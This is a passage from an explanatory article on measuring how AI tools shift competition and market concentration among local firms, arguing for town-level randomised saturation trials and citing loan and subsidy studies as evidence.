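| 50 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 1,000 |
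| 80 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10.0 | – | – | 1,000 |

When all 100 shops have the tool, each sells 10 again and the gain disappears. But if one shop gave up the tool, its sales would fall to about 7, so it has a reason to keep paying for it. If the AI company charged each shop 0.5, the shops would together be 50 worse off than before, and the AI company would have 50 more. A trial of only the first five shops would miss this shift in power.

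The remedy is to randomise whole towns as well as shops, which statisticians call a randomised saturation design. Researchers could draw lots to decide whether none, half or all of a town's shops get the tool, then draw lots again to choose the shops in the half-covered towns. Comparing shops without the tool in half-covered towns with shops in towns that have no access would show how much shops lose when their competitors have the tool. Comparing fully covered towns with towns that have no access would show how the policy affects the whole market. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests of whether higher coverage affects people who did not receive the treatment.

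*Indirect Effects of Access to Finance* (Cai and Szeidl, 2022) reports a trial of this kind with loans, covering 3,173 firms in 78 markets, each similar to a mall or bazaar, in a Chinese city. Loan officers visited 80 percent of firms in 37 markets, half the firms in 10 markets and none in the other 31. Receiving the offer raised a firm's sales by about 10 percent, but its sales fell by about 9 percent if all its competitors received the offer too, so the two effects almost cancelled out.

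Customers still gained, because firms with access to the loans cut prices and improved their service. Cai and Szeidl estimate that the loans earned borrowers 74 percent a year, mostly at competitors' expense. They put the return to society at 60 percent, mostly from gains to customers. An AI policy could likewise give the public better and cheaper services without changing the balance of power between firms.

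A simulation in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (Demiroglu, 2026) suggests how large the error from an ordinary trial could be. In a market of four firms, subsidising all of them raised each firm's profit by about 46 units. Comparing subsidised with unsubsidised firms in the same market suggested a gain of about 150, because the subsidy also hurt the firms that did not get it. When half the firms in every market received the subsidy, none of the methods could recover the true figure. When coverage varied between markets and a lottery chose the firms, the better methods came within 10 percent of it. Demiroglu did not check the simulation against a real market, so the exact numbers matter less than the need to vary coverage.

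Most trials of AI were not designed to measure these effects. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* acknowledges that its retail experiments leave out competitors' responses, such as new prices or advertising. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that an AI tool for writing cover letters raised workers' chances of hearing back from employers. But that estimate compares workers with and without the tool in a market the tool had already changed, so it does not show whether employers contacted more people overall.

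A trial aimed at concentration would need to record several results in every town:

- the market shares of the largest and smallest firms
- how many firms open and close
- wages, including those of people who never use the tool
- prices and quality for customers
- how much local firms pay to AI suppliers

Researchers would have to count firms that close during the trial, since surveying only the surviving firms would make the policy look more successful than it was. They would also need many towns. Even with 10,000 shops, a trial in two towns would only compare one town with another, so a new factory in either could distort the result.

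Town-level trials suit restaurants, repair shops and other businesses with local customers. They are less useful for software companies, which compete in a national or world market, and they cannot measure how a nationwide programme changes AI companies' power over the government. South Korea is offering its free service to the whole country at once, so there will be no towns without it for comparison. It could still offer training, business grants or larger usage allowances in randomly chosen towns first, to measure what each adds to free access.
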